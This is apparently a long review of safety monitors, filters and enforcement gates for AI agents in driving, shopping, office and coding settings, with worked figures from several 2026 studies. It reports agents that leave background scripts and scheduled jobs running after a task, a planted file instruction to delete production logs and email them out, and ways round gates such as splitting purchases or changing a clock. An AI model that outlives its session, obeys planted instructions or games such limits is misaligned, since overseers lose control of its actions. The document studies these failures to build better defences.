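| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | no training on this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The two short-sighted policies both learned from a reward for each single answer and differed only in where the reward came from. One was scored against the reference policy's answers. The other was scored by a language model, which had to work out from the description whether the action would keep the car safe. So rewarding single answers can work, but only if the scoring is based on prior knowledge of where each answer leads. In this simulation, that knowledge came from a reference policy that had already solved the problem, but no such reference exists for most things people want agents to do. ReGuard didn't need one because it learned from the results of trying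 actions in the simulator.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached the goal in 31.7% of runs. Its score and GPT-5's show what general-purpose models could do in 2024 and 2025 without training for the task and with little or no reasoning. They do not indicate how well current models would perform.

### A good fallback behind a late monitor

The researchers then used the same trained ReGuard filter on three unmodified Llama models of different sizes, each driving in turn. When ReGuard's monitor returned a negative value, the filter overrode the model.

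The main baseline was modelled on Llama Guard, Meta's widely used safety classifier. Because Llama Guard wasn't designed to judge steering, Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent on 200,000 examples from the simulator. They labelled an action unsafe if the next state was a failure and safe otherwise, so the classifier learned to check only one step ahead. It stopped the run whenever it classified an action as unsafe.

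ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers. The classifier could only stop, so its success rate was, unsurprisingly, no higher than with no filter. The researchers therefore gave it a better fallback, the short-sighted policy with the informed judge, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. This made no substantial difference to the success rate, because by the time the classifier intervened, it was usually too late to steer clear.

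The size of the obstacles shows why. In the units of the driving prompt, each obstacle is a circle with a radius of 10 m, and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle whose centre is d metres away can clear it with its tightest turn only if √(d² + 12²) is at least 12 + 10, so d must be at least 18.4 m. The car therefore has to start turning at least 8.4 m before the obstacle's edge. But it covers 5 m per decision, so a one-step check triggers only when the edge is less than 5 m away, which is too late for any turn to avoid a collision.

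The one-step check in the lorry example failed in the same way, by raising the alarm too late for full braking to work. The shielding test shows that a better fallback can't make up for a late alarm. A monitor and its fallback have to match, because what the fallback can do determines how early the monitor must intervene. ReGuard learns both from the same values, so it tends to intervene while its fallback can still work.

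The classifier had the lowest failure rate in the test but helped least, so choosing a filter by failure rate alone would have been a mistake. Pandya and colleagues point out that the classifier achieved this rate by switching off the simulation just before the crash. The simulated car has no brakes and can only steer, so it could not have stopped.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a simple safeguard against this kind of mistake. It describes a robot with four fallbacks, which it tries in order: brake, back up to an earlier position, plan again, and call a human operator. The paper recommends that developers report how often the robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is useless.

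### Five clicks before checkout

The shopping simulation has a clearer point of no return than the driving one. An agent receives a cart with up to ten items and must bring the total below $50 before checkout. It can remove at most five items, one click at a time.

Suppose the cart holds five items at $20 and five at $8, for a total of $140. If the agent removes the five $20 items, $40 remains, so the best margin it can reach at checkout is $10. If its first click instead removes an $8 item, the total falls to $132, but the agent has only four clicks left. Using them all to remove $20 items would leave $52 in the cart, so the best margin it can still reach is −$2.

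| Clicks used | Best play | One $8 item first, then best play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $140 | $140 |
| 1 | $120 | $132 |
| 2 | $100 | $112 |
| 3 | $80 | $92 |
| 4 | $60 | $72 |
| 5 | $40 | $52 |

The recovery window is zero because the failure can't be avoided after the click that causes it. The detection lag is four clicks for anyone who watches only the total, which falls with every click. A good click and one that causes the failure both bring the cart closer to the budget, so a check on the next state can't distinguish them. The value function distinguishes them by taking into account how many clicks are left.

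Pandya and colleagues describe a run in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model made this kind of mistake, removing items without accounting for the larger ones that would still be in the cart at checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o both removed the right five items, and GPT-4o also removed the most expensive ones first.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), while the Llama models without a filter succeeded with four or five (50% to 62.5%). With so few carts, ReGuard beat the model it was built from by only two. The test shows that the method can learn to plan five clicks ahead on a web page. It can't show that a specialised filter is better than a capable general model, and GPT-4o did equally well without any training for the task. The researchers suggest that general models may already know safe strategies for common situations on the web.

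### Advice to a simulated driver

In the third simulation, ReGuard can only give a driver one sentence of advice, and the driver decides what to do. This is the situation Bajcsy and Fisac had in mind, because the advice affects the car only through the driver's response. The driver is another language model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama with one of two characters. The ordinary driver has no special instructions. The other listens only to advice that sounds very urgent and otherwise does something different from what ReGuard recommends, so a warning that doesn't sound urgent enough can be worse than no warning.

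The researchers tested advice given at every step and advice given only when the monitor flagged the driver's next action. They also tested advice from the original, untrained Llama model at every step.

| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | none | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when its monitor objected | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | untrained model, every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
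| Ordinary | ReGuard, every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Needs urgency | none | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, when its monitor objected | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Needs urgency | untrained model, every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

ReGuard helped both drivers, but the adviser's prompt already contained the correct action, which the researchers had computed with the reference policy. For the second driver, they also told the adviser that only urgent advice would work. The adviser therefore only had to learn how to phrase a known answer.

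That left little to learn with the ordinary driver. The untrained model reached 82.4% by passing on the answer, and safety training added 2.5 percentage points. With the driver who needs urgency, training added 10.4 points. In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of an obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. This driver still crashed or left the road in almost half of all runs, although the adviser had information about both the right action and what would persuade the driver to take it.

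Timing mattered more than phrasing for the ordinary driver. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor flagged a problem, it did so at 62.1% of steps, and the success rate was about 21 percentage points lower than with constant advice. The adviser had access to the correct action in both cases, so the steps without advice probably account for most of the gap. A filter that intervenes as rarely as possible depends on being able to correct the situation later, which is riskier when the correction is advice that the driver may ignore.

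The simulation also departs from the roadmap in *Human-AI Safety*, which calls for a filter that can handle the worst response in a whole range. ReGuard trained against one fixed driver at a time, so it learned how that driver responds, much as it might learn how a car responds to steering. A worst-case filter would face a harder problem. If the range allowed the driver to ignore all advice, nothing the adviser said could improve V, and the filter would have no useful action left. The range must therefore assume that people respond to at least some warnings. Finding out how real people respond would require studying people, since the simulated driver is scripted.

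Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that developers could misuse such methods. The same method that learns which words steer people away from danger could learn which words steer them towards a purchase. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that planning for a wide range of responses, rather than only the most likely one, would make a filter harder to exploit this way.

### What the filter would need outside the simulator

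Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for ReGuard, and the errors they measured in its monitor show why. The monitor predicts whether ReGuard's own fallback could keep the car safe after a proposed action. It was right 99% of the time when the fallback would succeed, but when the fallback would fail, it still passed 44% of the actions as safe.

The monitor's values were otherwise close to those of the reference policy, so they reflected fairly accurately what an excellent driver could still do. The fallback that had to take over was not quite as good. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires a monitor that is accurate about its own fallback, and ReGuard's isn't accurate enough. Overriding a little early, as many learned filters do, would catch some of these cases but lead to more overrides.

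The discount factor also limits how far ahead a filter can detect failures. With the simple margins from the first section and a γ of 0.99, a filter misses failures more than 68 steps away. The simulations were too short for this to matter, since the shopper has five clicks and the car needs about 18 steps to reach a goal 90 m away. In a much longer task, the driving version would classify long but safe routes as failures, because it also checks whether the car can reach its goal. The discounted value of a goal that the car is sure to reach in n steps is 2γⁿ − 1, which is negative from 69 steps on.

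This limit is measured in steps, so the time it covers depends on the length of each step. With the same γ, a filter that checks one decision a day looks more than two months ahead, while one that checks a click every few seconds looks only a few minutes ahead. The designer can use longer steps to catch slow effects, but the filter then has fewer chances to intervene.

The largest obstacle is the need for a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. The shopping filter took 80,000 training iterations, which ran for 150 hours on a single graphics card. If each iteration was one click, that makes 16,000 checkouts. Nobody can collect 16,000 outcomes by trial and error for actions whose effects take a month to appear, and the failures would also do damage. Someone would first have to build a simulator of those effects, which would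 require knowing what the effects are.

One alternative is to let another AI model decide whether a situation counts as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tried this with eleven vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text. They showed the models 250 images in which a robot arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the harmless scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. A filter trained on these labels would treat almost half of all failures as acceptable. The researchers therefore trained their own filter on exact distances from the simulator instead. These failures were also visible in a single image, which can't be expected of delayed effects.

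Another option is to ask a language model to forecast an action's effects. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent changes the system-wide version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. Before each action, the guardrail asks a language model to predict both the next screen and the long-term consequences. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up. If the forecast violates a safety policy, the agent has to reconsider the action. The guardrail reached a safety score above 97% on two benchmarks, but one contained only immediate risks.

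*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on newer models, such as GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. In office-style tasks, using forecasts to decide which actions to block raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as many tokens. In household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

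The researchers asked seven models to predict risks up to six actions ahead in the office tasks. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting more than one action ahead. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions are harmless and a model that misses the few dangerous ones is still right most of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with trial runs, carrying out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the result. For one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, this gave a safety score of 84.7, compared with 85.1 for the forecasts and 76.8 without a guardrail. Reliably knowing the result of the next step was no better than having a language model predict it, and violations still occurred later in the run. The short-sighted monitor in the driving test had the same weakness.

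Another result parallels the classifier that stopped the simulation. When the researchers inverted the content of the forecasts, the same agent's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task-completion score fell to 13.7, from 82.4 with correct forecasts. The agent got so little done that it had few opportunities to break a rule.

All these methods require someone to define what counts as failure. Filters that work from camera images usually learn the margin from observations with failure labels, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, so they aren't trained to avoid kinds of failure that the labels leave out. Tabbara and colleagues partly address this by letting the user name a hazard in words, such as "avoid the milk box", while the filter is running. In one task, the robot hit the named object in 26% of runs when that object had appeared in the filter's training, but in 52% of runs when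 the object was new.

Seo and colleagues go further and try to avoid failures that nobody has named. Their filter uses a group of predictors trained on the same data and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. The predictions are similar where the data are plentiful. If they differ more than they did on almost all of a separate set of familiar recordings, the filter counts the situation as a failure and steers away from it.

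The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. A learned filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30%, and the new filter reduced it to 20%. But the new filter overrode 38% of actions instead of 7%, and the arm ran out of time in 8% of runs instead of 1%.

This works for dangers that look unfamiliar when the agent first encounters them. A familiar action with a delayed effect is harder to catch. Suppose several predictors learn from thousands of recordings in which an agent changes the system's Python version, and every recording ends as soon as the project runs, before anything breaks. The predictors will then agree that the change is safe.

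## Office agents whose tool calls cannot be undone

Office agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, change a permission, send an email or pay an invoice. ReGuard's training would need a simulator that predicts the effects of these calls, and nobody has one for an office. But the software that runs an agent normally logs every call and its result. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a safety filter from such logs and prove an upper limit on the risk of irreversible harm. The limit holds for any language model the agent uses, so a company can change models without repeating the analysis.

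Ordinary file operations meet the proof's assumptions fairly well, but a scheduled job or an email can violate them because its effects continue after the agent has stopped.

### A filter built from logs

The full record of an agent's work keeps growing, so the filter reduces it to a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses in advance. In the paper's main test, these facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, has received confirmation for a change, and has already made a destructive call. Together, these facts make up the state. For each state, the filter keeps a list of permitted calls, which always includes HALT, a call that ends the task and hands control to a human.

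Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that call a in state s leads to state s′. The highest probability of harm within k more calls is then

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. V is 1 in any state where harm has happened and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other state without harm.

This V is a probability of harm, so lower values are better, whereas the car's safety value function measured a margin. Baheri and Wei assume that the language model picks the worst permitted call every time, so the filter has to remove enough calls from its lists to make even that worst case acceptable. The car's V was based on the best possible effort to stay safe, because the filter could take over the brakes. Under that assumption, V here would be zero wherever harm had not yet happened, because the agent could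 always halt, and halting counts as safe in their mathematical model.

Suppose an agent can do harm by giving itself write permission to a production system and then deleting something there. Each of these calls works 88% of the time and otherwise has no effect. With two calls left, V is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. With ten calls left, the agent can repeat a failed call, so V is almost 100%. If the filter forbids the permission call until someone has confirmed the change, the agent cannot make an unconfirmed deletion.

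In practice nobody knows P exactly, so the method estimates it from the logs and puts an error margin around each estimate. If the estimate uses n logged examples of a call in a given state, and the call has m possible results, the margin is

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^m − 2) R/δ))

R is the number of state–call pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one margin is wrong, which the paper sets at 5%. The engineer has to choose n before looking at the logs, because how often an agent uses a call depends on the results of earlier calls. The recursion then shifts at most β/2 of the probability from each call's safest results to its riskiest.

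The certificate is the value this gives for the start of a task of T calls. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no controller that makes only permitted calls has a risk of causing harm higher than the certificate. An algorithm starts by permitting every call and removes calls one at a time until the certificate is within a chosen risk budget.

Baheri and Wei checked this in a grid world where they knew the true probabilities. They built filters from 100 separate sets of 12,000 logged episodes, with a risk budget of 10%. The true worst-case risk was below the certified bound every time, but the bounds were loose. The true risk averaged 0.8%, against a certified 7.4%.

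Logs alone are weak evidence that a harmful result is rare. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and all 4,000 logged uses went well. With R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β/2 is 3.2%, so the recursion assumes the call does harm about once in 31 uses. An agent that could make this call ten times would have a calculated risk of 28%. Lowering that to 5% would require about 158,000 logged uses without harm. A useful certificate therefore depends mostly on finding a few calls that, if forbidden, would cut off the routes to harm.

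### A hazard missing from the logs

The main test took place in a simulated file system. The agent had to write to a production directory after getting confirmation, which it could find by reading files. It could cause harm either by gaining access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. Tasks ended after ten tool calls, and the risk budget was 5%.

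Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either route. They built several filters from these logs and tested each against an adversary that always chose the worst permitted call. The table shows averages over 200 repetitions.

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with the adversary | State–call pairs forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in: treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
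| Forbids anything logged fewer than ten times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust recursion | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter assigned the harmful routes zero probability because they never occurred in the logs. It therefore certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary caused harm every time. The robust filter assumes the worst possible result for any call with too few logged uses, so it blocked both routes by forbidding about four of the 96 pairs. The scripted agent still completed its task 99% of the time.

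The filter needs an engineer to list every result that a call can have in each state. It can then protect against a harmful result that has never occurred and so isn't in the logs, but the guarantee no longer holds if that result is missing from the list.

The researchers then tested the same filter with seven controllers. These were the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, with each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of those episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm. Without it, the share that did ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. For any one controller, 150 episodes without harm are still consistent with a true harm rate of up to 2%.

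When the filter refused a call, the language model could try again, but four refusals in a row ended the task. Retrying helped the three-billion-parameter model, which tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. After a refusal, it went back to get the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. At the less random setting, the smallest model always started with the same forbidden call and never completed the task.

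Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Its weakness matters less here than in most tests because the certificate also covers a controller that is trying to do harm. Whether the certificate holds in a real office depends on its assumptions.

### Harm and history that the state leaves out

One assumption is that harm shows up in the state. This works when an agent deletes a protected file, but the assumption is harder to meet when the harm is something extra the agent leaves behind. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent left an unwanted extra reminder and still passed all 12 checks of whether it had reached its goal. A filter that got its facts from such checks would also miss the reminder.

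The state must also include all relevant history. Suppose a manager confirms a change in the morning and withdraws the confirmation at noon. If the state records only that a confirmation has arrived, it is the same before and after noon, even though a write call that was authorised in the morning would be harmful in the afternoon.

Baheri and Wei calculate how much such hidden history can add to the certificate. They define η as the most that history can change the probabilities of a call's results, summing the sizes of the changes over all results. Any increases must be matched by equal decreases, so at most η/2 of the probability can move from harmless results to harmful ones. Over T calls, this adds at most Tη/2 to the certificate.

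In the file-system test, T is 10. If η is 0.01, history shifts at most half a percentage point of probability per call, but the surcharge is 10 × 0.01/2 = 0.05, the test's whole risk budget.

The researchers looked for hidden history in their logs by comparing the results of the same call after different previous states. The largest difference was 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the certificate if it were real. It was probably noise, because randomly shuffling the data could produce differences of up to 0.20. The researchers found no sign of hidden history, but they couldn't rule out an η above 0.01.

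The comparison can detect some mistakes. When the researchers deleted the fact about confirmation from the state, the comparison raised a warning for four of the seven pairs it could test. But it uses only the state just before the current one, so it could easily miss the influence of something the agent did fifty calls earlier or in last week's session, where the cause of a delayed effect is likely to be.

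### When halting is not a safe stop

Baheri and Wei also assume a safe stop, which is why V is 0 after HALT.

Suppose an agent schedules a job at 16:00 that will email a report to every customer at midnight, and the report contains private data. At 16:05 the agent proposes a forbidden call, and the filter halts the agent. In the model, the task has ended safely, but the server still sends the report at midnight. More logs of the same kind wouldn't correct the certificate, because each log ends when the agent halts, and the harm comes after the last call that T counts.

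If halting is the only fallback, the recovery window is zero, because halting the agent even one second after it schedules the job doesn't cancel the job. If the fallback cancels pending jobs before halting, the point of no return moves to midnight and the recovery window is eight hours. The filter then needs a record of the pending job in its state and permission to cancel it. If the first customer complains at nine the next morning, the detection lag is seventeen hours when the fallback only halts the agent and nine hours when it also cancels pending jobs.

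Another option is to treat scheduling the job as the irreversible call, so that the filter has to check the job's contents at 16:00. This is the only option for an ordinary email, because nobody can reliably recall one after it has left the server.

Agents have left processes running. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord. One researcher asked an agent to write a timestamp into a file and watch whether the file became out of date. The agent started two background scripts that looped forever, and reported "Setup Complete!" In response to another request, an agent created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Halting either agent then would have left its scripts or scheduled job running.

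Sometimes a stop command doesn't reach work that is already under way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports three attempts by a user to stop a 30-second command by pressing Ctrl-C. Each time, the tool immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports a similar fault on high-performance computers. Stop signals reached an agent but not the simulation it had launched, until the developers changed the supervising program to signal every process.

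In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether cancelled tool calls could still take effect in six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan counts an action as carried out once the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for example when it has handed over an email for delivery. In all six, at least one kind of cancelled tool call still took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

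Five of the frameworks can also pause an agent until a human approves an action. In all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent the other action. In one experiment, live language models triggered this flaw in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so they did not trigger the flaw.

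Khan proposes a separate program that every outgoing action must pass through. It holds actions back while a human decides and refuses them after a cancellation. In the tests it blocked every violation, provided no tool could reach the outside world another way. If the midnight job also had to send its emails through such a program, the program could still stop them eight hours after the agent had halted.

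### Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a gate that controls every outgoing action can enforce only some rules. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes that a rule suits a runtime check if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and mistakes are hard to undo. Koch applies these criteria to an agent that buys supplies for a company. Ordering only from approved vendors meets them, as does asking a human before any purchase above €5,000. Ranking suppliers fairly does not, so Koch leaves it mainly to the system's design, audits and human review. Unfair ranking can also be diffuse and may become visible only across hundreds of orders.

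However, an agent that places five orders of €1,200 spends €6,000 without triggering the €5,000 rule, so the rule has to cover the whole sequence of orders. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a general form for such rules, in which each rule takes the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability of violation.

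Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which rules a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible. The gate must prevent every violation, and it must not block or change anything if the agent's whole course of action complies with the rule. Ray shows that a gate can do both if and only if every violation becomes visible after a finite number of actions and the gate can work out from its records whether the actions so far comply.

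Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes it as a rule that forbids something bad, whereas a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually.

To enforce a safety property, the gate keeps a record of the agent's actions and refuses an action exactly when it would complete a violation. This method fails if some course of action breaks the rule only if it continues forever. At every step the agent could still end up complying, so the gate has to allow each action, and the agent breaks the rule.

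A cap on payments is a safety property, and one of Ray's examples limits the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient per day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient. With a cap of €1,000, it allows two payments of €400 and refuses a third payment of €300, although that payment would be harmless on its own. A gate can therefore control a diffuse effect, much as exposure limits do in automated trading.

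The agent could still pay €1,000 each to fifty recipients, so the company would also need a cap on the total paid to all recipients, which Ray's theory allows too. A daily cap needs a clock that the agent can't change, because otherwise the agent could get a new allowance by moving the date forward.

By contrast, a gate can't enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A missing confirmation could always arrive later, so no finite record shows a violation. But the gate has to allow or block the payment before it is sent, so it risks either allowing one that is never confirmed or blocking one that would have been.

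Some older enforcement mechanisms could handle this rule because they could hold actions back. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts how Fred Schneider introduced mechanisms that could only terminate a program, which limited them to safety properties. Jay Ligatti and colleagues then described "edit automata", which can also suppress, replace and insert actions. An edit automaton enforces the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works if the confirmation comes from a manager, but not if it comes from a recipient who is waiting for the money.

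When a rule requires an action, a deadline makes it possible to detect a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses deadlines to monitor traffic rules. One rule requires a self-driving car to start moving once the light is green and the way is clear, and the monitor registers a violation if the car hasn't moved within ten seconds. A payment rule could require confirmation within three days. If the third day ends without it, the gate can refuse all further payments, but it can't produce the confirmation or get the money back.

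Ray also considers what an agent does after a refusal. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, but once the gate refuses an action, one gives up and the other proposes a different violation. Records of runs without the gate therefore can't show how well it will work. In a test of one gate on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by assuming the worst controller throughout, but a monitor that forecasts an agent's behaviour from earlier runs does not.

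### Harm assembled from harmless steps

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that forecasts harm that no single action causes. In its example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step may look acceptable, but together they leak the data.

The language model Claude Sonnet attempted 40 simulated tasks in 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps each. After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions have been. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has accessed sensitive data and taken an irreversible action over the network is rated "violated".

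The monitor treats the sequence of levels as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which means that the chain never leaves it. In the training runs, an agent at "mild" stayed there for the next step 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the probability of a violation at the next step was 7%. An agent at "mild" therefore reaches "violated" within two steps with a probability of

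0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

The same calculation over five steps gives 46.3%.

These averages combine tasks with very different risks, so the monitor uses a separate chain for each of four categories. In communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps was 85.1% starting from the "mild" level and 96.9% starting from "elevated". In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every starting level.

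Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a point of no return if the probability of a violation within five steps is above 85%. This definition depends on what agents usually do next, whereas the car's point of no return depended on what anyone could still prevent. An agent at the "elevated" level hasn't sent the email yet, and a filter could still block it, so under the definition used for the car, the point of no return comes when the email is sent.

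The researchers tested the monitor on 72 of the 357 runs, which they had kept out of the training. Of these 72 runs, 38 ended in a violation. The researchers compared the monitor with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku, a smaller language model that judged one step at a time.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms in safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov chain for each task category | 94.7% | 11.8% |
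| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The Markov monitor raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, but it received the task category as an input, and the category alone could account for almost all of its success. Of the 357 runs, 200 were communication or data-handling tasks, and 180 of these ended in a violation. Only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task before the agent had done anything would catch 97% of the violations and raise false alarms in 12% of the safe runs.

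Another weakness is that the labelling software recorded whether an agent sent an email after accessing sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed all personal details would still count as a violator, which may help explain why all 100 communication runs ended in a violation.

The comparison with the language-model judge is also weak evidence about step-by-step checks in general, because the judge was given at most a few recent actions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each proposed call against the full history of the task. On two benchmarks that include hidden malicious instructions, the model reduced the rate of successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the agents' task performance fell by 2.8 points.

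Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of the model, whose chain has no state for a finished task, so an agent can only stay at its current level or move up. At "critical", for example, the probability of a violation is 7% per step, so the probability of avoiding one for 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Even a much smaller constant risk would make a violation certain in the long run.

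The result changes if agents can finish their tasks and stop, as the paper notes that real agents do. If an agent at "critical" also had a 14% chance of finishing at each step, the probability of a violation before it finished would be 7/(7 + 14), or one third. Like HALT, a "finished" state would be safe only if the agent left nothing running.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the risk levels with a neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's actions. They trained it on some of SafetyDrift's runs and tested it on others. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe ones. With the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents.

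DreamGuard's training labels also limit how far ahead it can warn. The risk label is highest at the hazardous step, decreases for earlier steps, and is zero for steps more than a fixed number before the hazard. The discount factor in ReGuard has a similar effect.

ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, also learns a Markov chain from earlier runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated cars and household agents rather than office work. In the household tasks, the strictest version halted the agent when the forecast risk was too high, which reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%. A milder version, which instead added a warning to the agent's instructions, reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% but kept more of the task completions (80.4%) than the strict version did.

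Wang, Poskitt and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which halting the agent would be the wrong response. A household agent is boiling water when the user asks it to fetch a parcel from the front porch. The safety rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the monitor halts the agent on the porch after eight minutes, the stove stays on and the agent can't go back to turn it off.

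## Coding agents that are lost before anything looks wrong

The filters for office agents relied on a list, made in advance, of calls that could do harm. When a coding agent fails, the step that ruins the task is often an ordinary command, such as a file search, that nobody could list as harmful. However, coding agents usually work in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that researchers can save, rewind and rerun. This lets them measure how long a run stays recoverable after a mistake, and how much later the first sign of trouble appears.

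### Three moments in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line. They took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with an automatic test for each task, and collected runs by seven models in three agent frameworks. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact numbers may not hold for current agents.

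A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked them against the full record. The labels mark the decisive error, the mistake that determined the failure, and its first observable sign, such as an error message. They also mark the step after which the agent never recovered. The paper calls this lock-in and treats it as the point of no return. A step is one round of reasoning followed by one action.

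Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into failure by about step 12. Among runs that showed any visible sign of trouble, the median first sign came at around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median recovery window was only one step, although the medians for the error and for lock-in were five steps apart. In 39.1% of the runs, the decisive error locked in immediately, while in 239 runs (about 20%) the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

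Like SafetyDrift's point of no return, these windows are based on what the agents did. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover, though they note that recovery may still have been possible. A filter with a fallback that recovers better than the agent would therefore often have more than one step in which to intervene.

### A website in the wrong directory

One run by GPT-5 shows how the three moments can occur at different times. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a directory where the program Git records changes. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

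By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong directory for the site. It then wrote every page there, and for 16 steps nothing produced an error. At step 23, it tried to add the finished site to the repository, and Git returned an error because the directory wasn't a repository. The recovery window was four steps and the detection lag was 17.

A check of each step on its own would have found no problem, because creating a web page is harmless and the pages may well have been good. Checking the current directory at step 3 would have revealed the mistake. Even at step 22, someone who noticed it could probably have moved the pages to the right place, so the run was unrecoverable only if the agent had to fix it without help.

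The most common mistakes were ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, which happened in 57.9% of the failed runs. The largest single group, 30.7% of all failures, began with an assumption that the agent never checked.

### What a monitor notices in time

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect lock-in during a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without revealing the outcome, and asked whether the run had already locked in. The test used 300 failed and 300 successful runs, each cut off at several points.

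The monitor was correct in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it missed most of the cases in which the run had locked in. It detected 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Depending on the version, it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in, when a warning could still have helped the agent.

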